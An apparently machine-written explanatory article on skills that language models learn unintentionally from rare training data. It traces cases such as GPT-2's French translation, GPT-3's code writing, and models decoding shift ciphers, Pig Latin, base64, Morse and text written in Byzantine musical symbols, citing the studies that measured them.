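# Unintended skills that language models learn from rare training data, and how developers find them

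## What an unintended skill is and how a model can pick one up from little data

Large language models learn to predict how a passage continues by training on a very large body of text. They also pick up skills that their developers never set out to teach. For example, a model may be able to decode rot-13, which shifts each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, or base64, which represents images and other data as plain characters. It may also be able to name the author of an unsigned paragraph. Some of these unintended skills come from a tiny share of the training text, while others have no known source in it.

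Developers care about unintended skills partly because a skill that nobody looked for may be dangerous. *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators* (Matuschak, 2023) quotes a press report of a talk by Dario Amodei, who was vice president of research at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic. Amodei worried that a developer could build a model that is very good at cyberattacks "and not even know that I've made that".

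### Pretraining, tokens and loss

Pretraining is the first and longest phase of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in its corpus, the documents the developer has gathered. A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, usually a word, part of a word or a single byte. A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens, usually by byte pair encoding. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) describes this as a procedure that starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the two neighbours that most often occur together into a new symbol. Frequent words end up as single tokens, while rare strings stay in fragments. GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in 2019, had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, built up from the 256 possible byte values.

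The paper on that model, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, writes the probability of a text as a product of next-token probabilities:

p(x) = p(s₁) · p(s₂ | s₁) · … · p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

The loss is the average surprise over those factors, −(1/n) Σ log₂ p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁), measured here in bits per token. A token adds nothing to the sum if the model gave it probability 1, one bit if the probability was 1/2, and six bits if it was 1/64. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to lower this average.

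Web corpora have a long tail of many kinds of content that each make up a tiny share of the whole. A badly predicted token on a page of encoded text adds as much to the loss as one in a news story, but there are far fewer such pages, so learning to predict them barely lowers the average. If one token in a million belongs to a certain kind of page, and a skill lowers the loss on each of those tokens by six bits, the average loss falls by 0.000006 bits per token. It is puzzling that models learn such skills at all when the improvement is so small.

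### What counts as an unintended skill

An ability is an unintended skill if nobody targeted it and the model succeeds at it well above chance without recalling the test items. A developer targets an ability by choosing data for it, setting a training objective for it, or building a benchmark to guide development. Testing a finished model to find out what it can do does not count as targeting.

The score expected from guessing depends on the task. The analogy questions on the old American SAT exam had five options each, so guessing yields 20%. GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, scored 65.2%. When the task is to decode a message, a random string of letters is almost never right, so even a low score may be well above chance.

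Recall is harder to rule out, and GPT-3's arithmetic is a useful example of how to do it. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, reports that the model solved 80.2% of three-digit additions and 94.2% of three-digit subtractions when the prompt included examples. OpenAI's researchers searched the training data for the 2,000 test problems of each kind, in two written forms, and found only 17 of the additions and 2 of the subtractions. They also noticed that the model often failed to carry a 1, which suggests that it was attempting the calculation rather than recalling a memorised table. However, their search would have missed sums set out in columns. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, also reports that arithmetic accuracy is highly correlated with how often the numbers in a problem occur in text corpora. GPT-3 was probably not reciting answers, but it was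 not applying one procedure equally well to all numbers either.

These checks don't cover how much of the training data bore on a skill, which can be a great deal, very little or nothing. *Implicit capabilities of language models*, a 2025 Cambridge doctoral thesis on abilities that arise from standard training although nobody trained for them directly, describes a case near the bottom of that range. In one experiment, models were trained on several datasets in sequence, and their internal activity afterwards encoded the order, though no document needed to state it. A simple classifier reading that activity told early material from late with about 90% accuracy, and with some further training the models could report the stage themselves.

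Unintended skills are easily confused with emergent ones. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, whatever the developer intended. For example, nobody trained GPT-3 to do arithmetic or unscramble words, but only its arithmetic jumped with size. The 13-billion-parameter version got two-digit sums right only half the time and every other operation less than 10% of the time. Its ability to unscramble words mostly improved smoothly as the model grew.

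Researchers dispute whether the jumps are real, though a model can have an unintended skill either way. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises Schaeffer and colleagues' argument that the jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, since the probability of the right token often rises smoothly. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) cites contrary evidence from Du and colleagues, who found tipping points at particular values of the pretraining loss even with smooth scores, and who would define emergence by loss instead of model size.

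A latent ability is one that a model has but does not show under ordinary prompting. Elicitation means bringing it out with better prompts, examples or fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset). Matuschak's example is chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. People discovered it long after OpenAI had built GPT-3. It is not always clear whether an ability is latent or learned from the prompt. When asked to remove random punctuation from between the letters of a word, GPT-3 succeeded 8% of the time without examples and 67% of the time with a hundred examples in the prompt. The skill could be called latent, but OpenAI's researchers thought the model was learning the task as it processed the prompt.

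### Why predicting the next token favours a decoding rule

To use rot-13, a model has to learn to replace each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, wrapping round after z. For example, "dog" becomes "qbt", because d becomes q, o becomes b and g becomes t. Since the alphabet has 26 letters, applying the same step again restores the original.

Base64 works on bits. A computer stores each of the three letters as a byte, which is eight bits. The encoder joins the 24 bits into one row, cuts the row into four groups of six, and reads each group as a number from 0 to 63. It then looks up each number in a fixed list, where 0 to 25 are capital letters, 26 to 51 are lowercase letters, 52 to 61 are digits, 62 is the plus sign, and 63 is the slash.

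| Step | Result for "dog" |
|---|---|
| Byte values | 100, 111, 103 |
| In groups of eight bits | 01100100 01101111 01100111 |
| In groups of six bits | 011001 000110 111101 100111 |
| As numbers | 25, 6, 61, 39 |
| As characters | Z, G, 9, n |

In base64, "dog" becomes "ZG9n". Rot-13 always replaces a given letter with the same letter, but in base64 the result also depends on the letter's position. Adding a space before "dog" changes the encoding to "IGRvZw==", where the equals signs fill an incomplete group.

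Suppose that a web page prints a phrase and then its base64 form. The example in the blog post *LLMs Understand Base64* is "What is 2 + 3?", which becomes "V2hhdCBpcyAyICsgMz8=". A model that treats the 64 characters as equally likely has a prediction loss of six bits on each one, or 114 bits for the nineteen characters before the equals sign. Memorising the string removes that loss only on this page and copies of it. Learning the encoding rule removes it on every such page, and requires only one list of 64 characters and one way of regrouping bits. If the page prints the encoded string first, the decoding rule lets the model predict the phrase. Knowledge of English may suggest that a digit follows "2 +", but only the encoded string shows that the digit is 3. The post describes this for masked tokens, which are gaps that a model has to fill in, but the same reasoning applies to predicting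 the next token.

A model that can decode Base64 may not have learned the standard algorithm. Base64 encodes each group of three bytes independently, so a model could decode a good part of ordinary English by memorizing the encodings of common three-letter chunks, without handling bits. Testing the model on unusual text can show which method it uses.

A model also won't necessarily learn a rule that would lower its loss. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia, a family of small models with copies saved at many points in training. They tested five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten versions of each that differed in their random starting values. On a task that required continuing a repeated sequence, all ten versions of the two largest sizes succeeded. Some of the smaller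 models never did, and the rest succeeded at different points in training. The improvement was abrupt and coincided with new attention patterns, which determine how much a model draws on each earlier token. When the researchers copied the patterns of up to sixteen components into the last saved model that still failed, they recovered most of the missing performance.

The result may not carry over to base64 in a large model, because repetition is common in text and these models are tiny by current standards. Still, it suggests that one model's failure at a cipher is weak evidence that its training data contained nothing it could have learned the cipher from.

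### Three routes to a skill

Direct examples are the simplest source. Tutorials that print encoded strings beside plain ones show how base64 works, and an English article that quotes a French proverb and translates it gives an example of translation. Radford and colleagues speculated that a sufficiently large model would learn to perform tasks demonstrated in ordinary text "in order to better predict them". A few such examples can teach a model a lot if they all follow one rule.

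A model can also build a skill by combining more common ones. The best early evidence comes from word puzzles given to GPT-3. OpenAI's researchers thought the puzzles were too artificial to be likely in the training corpus, although they could not confirm this. Given examples in the prompt, GPT-3 restored words whose letters had been cycled, such as "lyinevitab" for "inevitably", 38% of the time. It did so even though it read text as tokens, which covered about 0.7 of a word on average and did not show it the individual letters. The task draws on spelling, vocabulary and the habit of continuing patterns, all of which a model can learn from common text. But a model cannot always combine such skills successfully, and GPT-3 restored reversed words less than 1% of the time.

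*What do Large Language Models Learn beyond Language?* (Madasu and Srivastava, 2022) adds some support from a different kind of evidence. On 19 non-linguistic tasks, including calculation and reasoning over strings, models pretrained on text clearly outperformed comparable models without pretraining, even when the text was computer code or came from an artificial language. The pretrained models had probably gained a general ability to work with sequences, since facts from particular documents could hardly explain the advantage. An assembled skill would need parts of this kind.

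A model can also pick up an unintended skill through its tokenizer. Erziev (2025), in *À la recherche du sens perdu*, found that several leading models could read English written in symbols that look like gibberish, including Byzantine musical notation. UTF-8, the usual way of storing characters, uses one byte for a plain Latin letter and two to four for rarer symbols. Erziev replaced each letter with a rare symbol whose last eight freely usable bits held the letter's code, and kept the other bits fixed throughout a message. This gave 4,342 possible schemes. The test message was "say abracadabra", and a model passed if its reply contained something close to that word. Without any hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet understood 301 schemes and Claude 3.5 Haiku understood 90. According to the overlap figures, they had only 65 in common.

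People probably don't publish English in hundreds of such alphabets. Erziev guesses that the tokenizer breaks each rare symbol into bytes, some fixed and some varying. The fixed part would then look like filler repeated between letters, as in "a!b!r!a", and the varying part like a letter shifted by a constant amount. Models can often read text altered in either way. Erziev calls this explanation "pure speculation" and doubts that tokenization alone is enough. If models of one family share a tokenizer, the lack of agreement between them is another reason for doubt.

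### GPT-2 and French

The oldest well-documented case is GPT-2's translation from French. Radford and colleagues built its corpus from pages linked in Reddit posts that had some approval from other users, about 8 million documents and 40 gigabytes of text. They removed pages that were not in English. They then gave the trained model a few pairs of English and French sentences joined by equals signs, followed by a new sentence to translate. The model scored 5 BLEU when translating into French, on a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how closely the wording matches a human translation. It scored 11.5 when translating into English, better than several systems built to learn translation without paired texts, though the best of those scored 33.5.

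The researchers wrote that this surprised them, and they searched the corpus for French. A language detector found 10 megabytes of it, about one part in 4,000 of the corpus and about 500 times less than earlier work on such systems had used. They also printed examples of the French that had not been filtered out, including a proverb followed by its translation and a quotation from a speaker who prefers the word "parfum" to "perfume".

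The team's selection of data worked against the skill, which is strong evidence that the skill was not a target. The team did want a corpus varied enough to contain demonstrations of many tasks, so it hoped for abilities of this general kind, but not for French. Success above chance is clear for translation into English. The evidence is weaker for translation into French, where the model scored slightly below word-by-word substitution from a bilingual word list. In *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023), a published conversation, Amodei remembers the result in much the same terms. Radford and colleagues reported how much other tests overlapped with the training data, but did not report this for the translation test. Still, 10 megabytes of French leave little room for the test sentences, and scores this low do not look like recitation.

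How the skill arose is less certain. The stray pairs are direct examples of translation, but the model translated much better into English, which suggests that it also drew on what it had learned from 40 gigabytes of English text. That would make the skill partly a case of assembly. Confirming that a model learned from examples found in its corpus requires removing them and retraining, as later researchers did with bilingual text.

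### What OpenAI staff did not expect of GPT-3

GPT-3 unexpectedly learned to write computer code, and much of the evidence comes from people's accounts. The New York Times' *Meet GPT-3. It Has Learned to Code (and Blog and Argue)* (2020) reported that this behaviour "surprised even the designers of GPT-3". One user, the product designer Jordan Singer, showed the model a few descriptions of phone apps with the matching code for a design tool. The model then produced such code from new descriptions, sometimes with flaws. *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless*, an article in MIT Technology Review, reported that another user, the web developer Sharif Shameem, used the model to generate page layouts from descriptions such as a button that looks like a watermelon.

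Amodei later told Midha that nobody had made an effort to curate code, and that when the team looked through the scraped data, "maybe 0.1% to 1%" of it was Python. He also remembered the model writing programs that could not have been on the code-sharing site GitHub. This suggests that it hadn't memorized them, but the evidence is his recollection, not a search of the training data like the one for arithmetic. The press report that Matuschak quotes also names Italian as a skill the model picked up, and says that OpenAI learned from a user's tweet that the model could make websites in JavaScript.

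In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) confirm that GPT-3 could write simple programs from short descriptions although it was "not explicitly trained for code generation", but they call the ability rudimentary. They wrote 164 new Python problems, each with automatic tests of whether the program worked. The GPT-3 version in their graph, which was far smaller than the full model at 12 billion parameters, solved none in a single attempt. GPT-J, a model half that size from outside OpenAI whose training corpus was 8% GitHub code, solved 11.4%. The two models differ in more than their data, but the gap is what one would expect if GPT-3's training data had contained just enough code for it to pick up the beginnings of the skill.

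Amodei concluded that if such a small share of Python did this much, more would do far better. Chen and colleagues deliberately trained for the coding skill that GPT-3 had picked up unintentionally. They fine-tuned GPT models on 159 gigabytes of Python from GitHub, and the resulting model, Codex, solved 28.8% of the same problems.

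## Tests of finished models on ciphers and unusual encodings

Ciphers are easier to study than broad skills such as French and Python, parts of which a model could pick up from many kinds of document. A researcher can write any message in any cipher, check the answer automatically, and switch from a common cipher to a rare one without changing the rule the model must apply. Developers also have little reason to collect data on most ciphers, so an early model that could read one had probably picked up the skill unintentionally.

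### Twenty-five shift ciphers

The English alphabet allows 25 shift ciphers, from rot-1 to rot-25. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading models, on all of them. They predicted that a model trained on web text would do better at tasks with many examples in that text than at equally simple tasks with few.

The researchers took 100 sentences from an online news service and encoded each one with every shift. The prompt gave the shift and showed one English sentence beside its encoded form, so the model only had to move each letter back by the stated number of places.

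GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences in rot-1 and 76% in rot-3, but only 2% in rot-2. It decoded about half of those in rot-13 and fewer than 3% in any of the remaining ciphers. GPT-3.5 decoded 21% in rot-13 and none in the other 24 ciphers.

To estimate how common each cipher is, the team searched C4, a public corpus of web pages, for phrases such as "Caesar cipher", "rot-13" and "the next letter in the alphabet". They read the matches, removed false ones, such as mentions of a gene called ROT2, and counted each document once. The three most common shifts were rot-1, rot-3 and rot-13. Rot-1 is the simplest example, Julius Caesar used rot-3, and online forum members use rot-13 to hide spoilers. Rot-13 appeared about 60 times as often as rot-2 and more than 100 times as often as rot-12.

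Shift ciphers help separate the effect of rarity from other kinds of difficulty, which usually occur together. A model may translate Icelandic worse than French because it was trained on less Icelandic, or because Icelandic has more complicated grammar. With shift ciphers, the sentences and the rule stay the same and only a number changes. If the size of the shift affects difficulty, larger shifts should be harder because they take more counting, and rot-2 should fall between rot-1 and rot-3. The obvious explanation for GPT-4's much worse performance on rot-2 is therefore that rot-2 is rarer in training data. Trouble identifying the letters inside tokens is probably not the cause, since GPT-4 correctly spelled 999 of 1,000 words that its tokenizer stores as single tokens.

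The frequency estimates are rougher than the scores. They rely on the assumptions that OpenAI's undisclosed corpus resembled C4 and that the number of pages mentioning a cipher is a good indicator of how many show examples of it. McCoy and colleagues also tried to count encoded words directly, but too many of them matched other strings. For example, moving each letter of "stop" back one place gives "rsno", which is also an abbreviation for the Royal Scottish National Orchestra.

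The researchers were puzzled that GPT-4 did better on rot-1 and rot-3 than on rot-13, which was by far the most common cipher in C4. They suggested that OpenAI's corpus might contain a different mix of documents than C4, since rot-13 appears mostly on forums and the other two mostly in articles that explain ciphers. A model may also learn more from one tutorial than from many forum posts, because a tutorial usually prints the plain text next to the encoded text, while a forum user hiding a spoiler has no reason to do so.

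GPT-4's mistakes were often fluent. Given a rot-8 sentence that decodes to "But this time, there may also be another reason", it answered "Say what you, think and then be silent." It seems to have had partial ability on at least one rare shift, though. It decoded the rot-2 form of "Well, if they don't come, so be it" as "Well, if there isn't cake, to be it", which counts as a failure but has most of the beginning and end right.

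These errors suggest that GPT-4 was partly guessing at plausible English. The team tested this by making less likely sentences, first replacing some words with surprising ones and then shuffling the result. On rot-13, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 51% on the ordinary sentences to 13% on the shuffled ones. Bayes' rule gives a reason to expect this:

P(plain text | encoded text) ∝ P(encoded text | plain text) × P(plain text)

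If a model knew the cipher perfectly, the first factor on the right would be zero for every candidate except the correct one, so the sentence's likelihood in English would not matter. A model with imperfect knowledge of the cipher gives several candidates a nonzero first factor, and it tends to choose the most natural English sentence among them.

### Pig Latin

Pig Latin, a children's language game, allows a finer test of the effect of frequency than shift ciphers, which have only three common variants. Speakers move the opening consonants of a word to the end and add "ay", which turns "frogs" into "ogsfray". Words that start with a vowel are handled differently by different speakers, so the game has several variants. McCoy and colleagues searched C4 and the Pile, two public corpora, for pages that mentioned Pig Latin and made clear which variant they used. They tested the four variants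 they found and a fifth that appeared in neither corpus.

| Ending for words that start with a vowel | "art" becomes | Instances in the Pile | Instances in C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| -way | artway | 68 | 32 |
| -ay | artay | 46 | 22 |
| -yay | artyay | 26 | 12 |
| -hay | arthay | 8 | 9 |
| -say | artsay | 0 | 0 |

When GPT-4 translated English sentences into the four variants of Pig Latin that occur in the corpora, its accuracy rose with each variant's frequency there, from 23% to 42%. The variants treat most words identically and differ only slightly in the rest, so differences in difficulty are very unlikely to explain the gap. Frequency had no significant effect on translation from Pig Latin to English. The researchers think removing an unfamiliar ending is easier than producing one.

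Researchers invented a language called Boar Etruscan, which adds "uv" where Pig Latin adds "ay". GPT-4 translated 39% of sentences correctly into Pig Latin, which was familiar from its training data, but only 13% into Boar Etruscan, which could not have been in that data.

The counts are small, which makes the result relevant to how little data a skill needs. But they don't measure how much Pig Latin was in GPT-4's training data, because OpenAI's corpus was probably larger than either of these corpora, and the search would have missed any page that used Pig Latin without naming it.

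C4 mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4 sorted 80% of word lists correctly into alphabetical order but 32% into reverse alphabetical order. C4 mentions ascending and descending order about equally often, and GPT-4 scored similarly on lists of numbers, with 82% correct in ascending order and 80% in descending order.

### What changes when models write out their steps

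In the tests above, the models answered without writing out intermediate steps. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) asked whether a model that works through a cipher letter by letter applies the rule or still relies on what it has memorised. They tested GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on seven-letter strings encoded with each of the 25 possible alphabet shifts. They sorted the strings into five groups by the probability GPT-2 assigned them, ranging from words such as "mariner" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw".

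GPT-4 scored zero on most shift ciphers when given a plain prompt. When it wrote out each decoded letter before giving the answer, its average score rose to 32%. It scored almost perfectly on an equivalent task that used numbers instead of letters, so it could evidently do the arithmetic but couldn't apply it reliably to the alphabet.

The researchers separated the possible causes by working out what pattern each would produce across the 25 shifts. A program that follows the rule would score 100% on all of them. A model that counts through the alphabet and sometimes slips would do worse as the count gets longer. The longest counts are in the middle of the range, because a shift of n can be undone by moving n places back or 26 − n places forward. If the chance of a slip is ε at each place, and slips are independent, the chance of decoding a seven-letter word is

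(1 − ε)^(7 × min(n, 26 − n))

If a model decodes a shift cipher by counting through the alphabet one letter at a time, in whichever direction is shorter, small errors add up over longer shifts. With a 1% chance of a slip at each step, it would decode a seven-letter word correctly 93% of the time for rot-1 and rot-25, 43% for rot-12 and 40% for rot-13. A model that had memorised common ciphers would instead do best on rot-13, where counting is least reliable.

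GPT-4's accuracy at decoding shift ciphers fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12 and recovered towards 25, but spiked at 13. The other two models behaved similarly. Accuracy also depended on the probability of the answer. On rot-13, GPT-4 decoded 70% of the most probable words and 26% of the least probable strings. The frequency of the shift, the amount of counting and the probability of the answer each had a separate effect in a statistical model that included them all.

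These results suggest another answer to the puzzle about rot-13. It is the most common shift, which should help models learn it, but it also takes the most counting. Rot-1 and rot-3 are also common, and they are easier because they take less counting.

The best evidence that GPT-4 has a separate rot-13 skill is that it sometimes made a mistake in its written steps but still gave the right answer. The table shows how often this happened in 100 attempts.

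| Type of answer | Rot-4 | Rot-13 |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable words | 34 | 55 |
| Least probable strings | 1 | 19 |

Knowledge of English can explain part of this. A model that has written S, T, A, Z may correct it to "stay" because that is a likely word. Knowledge of English doesn't help with nonsense strings, yet GPT-4 corrected 19 of those in rot-13 and only one in rot-4. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that it could also decode rot-13 directly from the encoded word to the plain one, which let it correct faulty steps.

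GPT-4 did better on the other shifts because it wrote out the letters. When the researchers told it to work through the same steps but print an asterisk in place of each letter, it did about as badly as with a plain prompt.

OpenAI trained o1 to reason at length before it answers, using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated several of the earlier tests on a preview version of o1. Its accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. The rarity of the cipher still seemed to matter for less probable sentences, on which the model did better in rot-13 than in the rarer rot-12. On probable sentences it did equally well in both.

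OpenAI hid o1's reasoning but disclosed how many tokens it took. The model also used far more reasoning tokens on the rarer cipher, even when it was just as accurate as on the more common one. A test that counts only right answers can miss this difference.

### Later models

The most complete recent comparison covers 18 models from 2024 and early 2025. Chen, Huang and Chen (2026), in *Strategy-Induct*, gave each model 25 words in each of the 25 shifts and asked it to reason in writing. The table shows some of the averages.

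| Model | Words decoded |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 44.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 54.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 98.4% |

Rare shifts are no longer much of an obstacle for a model like o3-mini, at least with probable words. The test included only the most probable of the five groups that Prabhakar and colleagues had used, and o1's results suggest that nonsense strings might still expose a weakness. Size matters within the Llama family, but the smaller GPT-4o mini almost matched GPT-4o, so training must matter as well.

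Some of the failures on rare shifts occurred because the prompts did not draw out skills the models had. In the study, models read three example questions without answers and wrote general instructions for the task. With these instructions, Llama 3.1 405B improved from 44% to 61% and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 30% to 58%. Among the largest models, the gains were greater on less common shifts, possibly because the instructions reminded the models to continue from the other end of the alphabet when they ran out of letters. One remaining error was that GPT-4o often confused the positions of S and T, the 19th and 20th letters, on rot-10.

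Instructions did little for Llama 3.1 8B, which reached only 2.6%. Yet *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) found that this model, like every other model it covered, can say what a Caesar cipher is. Asking a model whether it understands the cipher could therefore mislead a developer.

High scores are also weaker evidence of an unintended skill now than in 2023. Researchers have published cipher tests since then, and developers now train models on large sets of reasoning problems whose contents they rarely disclose. Nobody outside OpenAI can rule out that o3-mini was trained on ciphers. GPT-4's results are stronger evidence, because a developer who set out to teach shift ciphers would be unlikely to teach only three.

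Small models prefer some shifts to others even when there is nothing to decode. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave random strings to three small models from Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.2 families and measured the probability each model assigned to every shift from 0 to 25. A random string contains no evidence for any shift, so a model without preferences would give each a probability of 1/26. They averaged the log-odds over many strings, adjusting the results slightly towards equal odds. All three models had clear preferences, each with a different pattern. If the preferences came only from how common the ciphers are on the web, the patterns should have been more alike. Some of the preferences may have nothing to do with ciphers, since a model might favour certain numbers whatever the question.

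Applying a known rule is also different from discovering an unknown one. In *RASHID*, Bafna, Shim and colleagues (2026) disguised ten languages by giving each letter its own arbitrary replacement. A 26-letter alphabet has about 4 × 10²⁶ such substitutions, compared with 25 shift ciphers, so a codebreaker needs a lot of text and must study how often each letter occurs. The researchers wanted to study how models learn new languages, so they first checked whether the models could undo the disguise. The models could not, even with step-by-step instructions. The study's main model was GPT-5.1, so the result may not hold for stronger models released since.

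However, a model can follow some rules without having seen examples of them. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, described invented languages to GPT-4o and several open models without giving examples of correct output. The rules deliberately went against common patterns in text. Performance varied a lot, but some translations matched the answer key exactly. This supports the idea that models can assemble a new skill from more common ones, as GPT-3 seemed to do with its word puzzles. It also makes the 2023 results look less like a fixed limit, because a capable model can sometimes work out a rare cipher from a description, even though rare ciphers are harder for models than common ones.

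### Morse code, Bacon's cipher and base64

Shift ciphers are closely related to one another, so tests on them leave open whether frequency matters as much for other codes. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities*, Maskey, Zhu and Naseem (2025) encoded the same 501 texts in nine ways and counted how many each model recovered exactly. The four simplest encodings are the most useful here, including Atbash, which reverses the alphabet so that A becomes Z and B becomes Y, and Bacon's cipher, which turns each letter into a group of five As and Bs.

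| Code | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | o4-mini, with examples | Length in tokens, compared with plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rot-3 | 98% | 66% | 90% | 2.5 times |
| Atbash | 92% | 12% | 88% | 2.4 times |
| Morse | 96% | 81% | 88% | 6.9 times |
| Bacon | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7.9 times |

The researchers attribute the contrast between Morse code and Bacon's cipher to the training data. Both replace each letter with a short string of two symbols and make a text much longer in tokens, but Morse code is common on the web and Bacon's cipher is rare. This explanation is plausible, though they did not count how often either code occurs in a corpus.

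Morse code and Bacon's cipher are also less evenly matched than two shift ciphers. Written Morse normally has a space after each letter. In the example of Bacon's cipher that Maskey and colleagues print, the five-letter groups that stand for each letter run together, so "new" becomes ABBABAABAABABBA. A model has to divide this string into groups of five before it can decode any letters, and the tokenizer may already have split it in other places. The researchers also limited each answer to 1,536 tokens. A text in Bacon's cipher took up about 760 tokens on average, which left little room to copy out the groups separately and then decode them. Testing a version with spaces between the groups would show how much of the failure is due to the cipher's rarity.

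Rot-3 and Atbash are a fairer comparison because both replace each letter with a fixed substitute and lengthen the text by almost the same amount. GPT-4o did far worse on Atbash, as one would expect if Atbash is the rarer cipher. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o4-mini each did almost equally well on both, so a difference in frequency does not always lead to a difference in skill.

*CipherBank* (2025) reports a similar ranking, but with much lower accuracy. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B decoded 12.6% of texts in rot-13, 9.2% in Atbash, and none in the Vigenère cipher, in which a keyword determines how far each letter is shifted. Models in that study generally did better on text with a familiar structure, as GPT-4 had on natural sentences.

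Random strings such as access keys are a valuable test of base64 skill because knowledge of English does not help with them. Base64Bench, a 2025 benchmark, tests encoding and decoding on ordinary paragraphs, identifiers, imitation keys and long random strings. Models could not run code, and most answered without written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 did best. The leading models could handle random strings of moderate length, which suggests that they had learned at least part of the procedure and were not just recalling familiar strings.

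Models that handle base64 correctly may still not use the standard algorithm. Each base64 character depends on only one or two bytes, so a model could learn the code as a set of small lookup tables.

Scores for encoding and decoding are not directly comparable. To score encoding, the benchmark decodes the model's base64 with a standard program and compares the result with the original text. If the program cannot decode it, the model gets zero. If the model leaves out one base64 character, all the later bits shift by six places and the rest of the decoded message becomes gibberish, whereas a wrong letter in decoding affects only that letter.

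In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the base64 encoding of a short data record while composing a longer text, without running any code. Its accuracy was uneven. The output decoded to nearly all the ordinary text, with a hyphen in place of one underscore. Most of the mistakes were in a long random key, but 19 consecutive characters of the key were correct, which is hard to explain by luck or familiarity with the string.

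### English in Byzantine musical symbols

Claude can read English written in Byzantine musical notation. Base64, Morse code and rot-13 all have tutorials, but nobody has found anything similar for this encoding. Erziev discovered the ability while testing thousands of ways to replace letters with rare symbols. The blog post *Why does Claude Speak Byzantine Music Notation?* (2025) then examined how this particular replacement works.

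Unicode, the standard list of the world's characters, gives every character a number. The letter "a" is number 97. Adding 118,784 gives 118,881, the number of a Byzantine musical symbol, and the same addition turns each of the other letters into a different symbol. The result is like a shift cipher, except that it never wraps round to the start of the alphabet.

UTF-8 encodes each of these symbols as four bytes. The table shows the bytes for three letters and how o200k, a public tokenizer from OpenAI, splits them into tokens.

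| Letter | Unicode number | Number after adding 118,784 | Bytes in UTF-8 | Tokens in o200k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 97 | 118,881 | 240, 157, 129, 161 | 43120, 223, 94 |
| b | 98 | 118,882 | 240, 157, 129, 162 | 43120, 223, 95 |
| c | 99 | 118,883 | 240, 157, 129, 163 | 43120, 223, 96 |

The first two tokens are the same for every lowercase letter, so a model could learn to ignore them. The third token represents the last byte and identifies the letter. Its number increases in alphabetical order, except for a break at "m".

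The blog post tested many shifts, with six messages for each, and instructed the models to reply with only the decoded message. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often work out a small shift for itself, but did worse as the shift moved away from zero. One would expect this if it had learned from examples, since large shifts are rare. Yet it decoded messages nearly perfectly at a shift of 118,784, and failed when the shift was one or two larger.

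The way UTF-8 stores numbers is part of the explanation. The last byte of each symbol is always the letter's original number plus 64, so 97 becomes 161 and 98 becomes 162. In binary, "a" is 01100001 and the last byte of its symbol is 10100001, which differs only in the first two bits. The last six bits match because 118,784 is a multiple of 64, so adding it doesn't change them. A shift of 118,785 breaks the match, because the symbol for "a" then ends in the byte that should stand for "b".

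A model that had learned to connect each of these bytes with the letter that shares its last six bits would succeed at a shift of 118,784 and fail at the neighbouring shifts. At those shifts, it would also have to undo a shift of one or two letters, and it may not be able to do both without writing anything down. The repeated tokens alone cannot explain the failure, because they also appear when the shift is slightly larger.

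The blog post discusses the orderly token numbers as a possible cause but treats them as only a vague hint. A model does not receive the numbers themselves, so it has no direct information that token 95 follows token 94. The numbers could matter only if the model's internal representations of the tokens were also arranged in order. GPT-4o retained some ability when the shift was one larger, which is weak evidence for this idea. Anthropic has not published Claude's tokenizer, so outsiders cannot check whether it divides the symbols in the same way.

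Daniel Paleka suggested another possibility, that the model treats the repeated tokens as something like a control key. In ASCII, the older code for plain English characters, the control characters also lie 64 places away from a set of letters, which would explain why a model might have learned to subtract 64. But the same number also follows from the structure of UTF-8, so the match with the control key may be a coincidence.

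Erziev's wider results support an explanation based on bytes, but also show that it is incomplete. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could read about 7% of the original schemes, which put the letter's code in the last available bits of the symbol, but only 0.9% of a second set that put it in the first available bits, so the code's position clearly matters. However, the link between the last byte and the letter is the same in all 4,342 original schemes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet read only 1,299 of them even with the word "decipher" before the message. Something else must separate the schemes it can read from the rest, possibly the tokenizer, which may store some symbols as single tokens and so hide the last byte from the model.

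The skill does not always improve from one release to the next. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet read 177 schemes without a hint, but the October version read 93.

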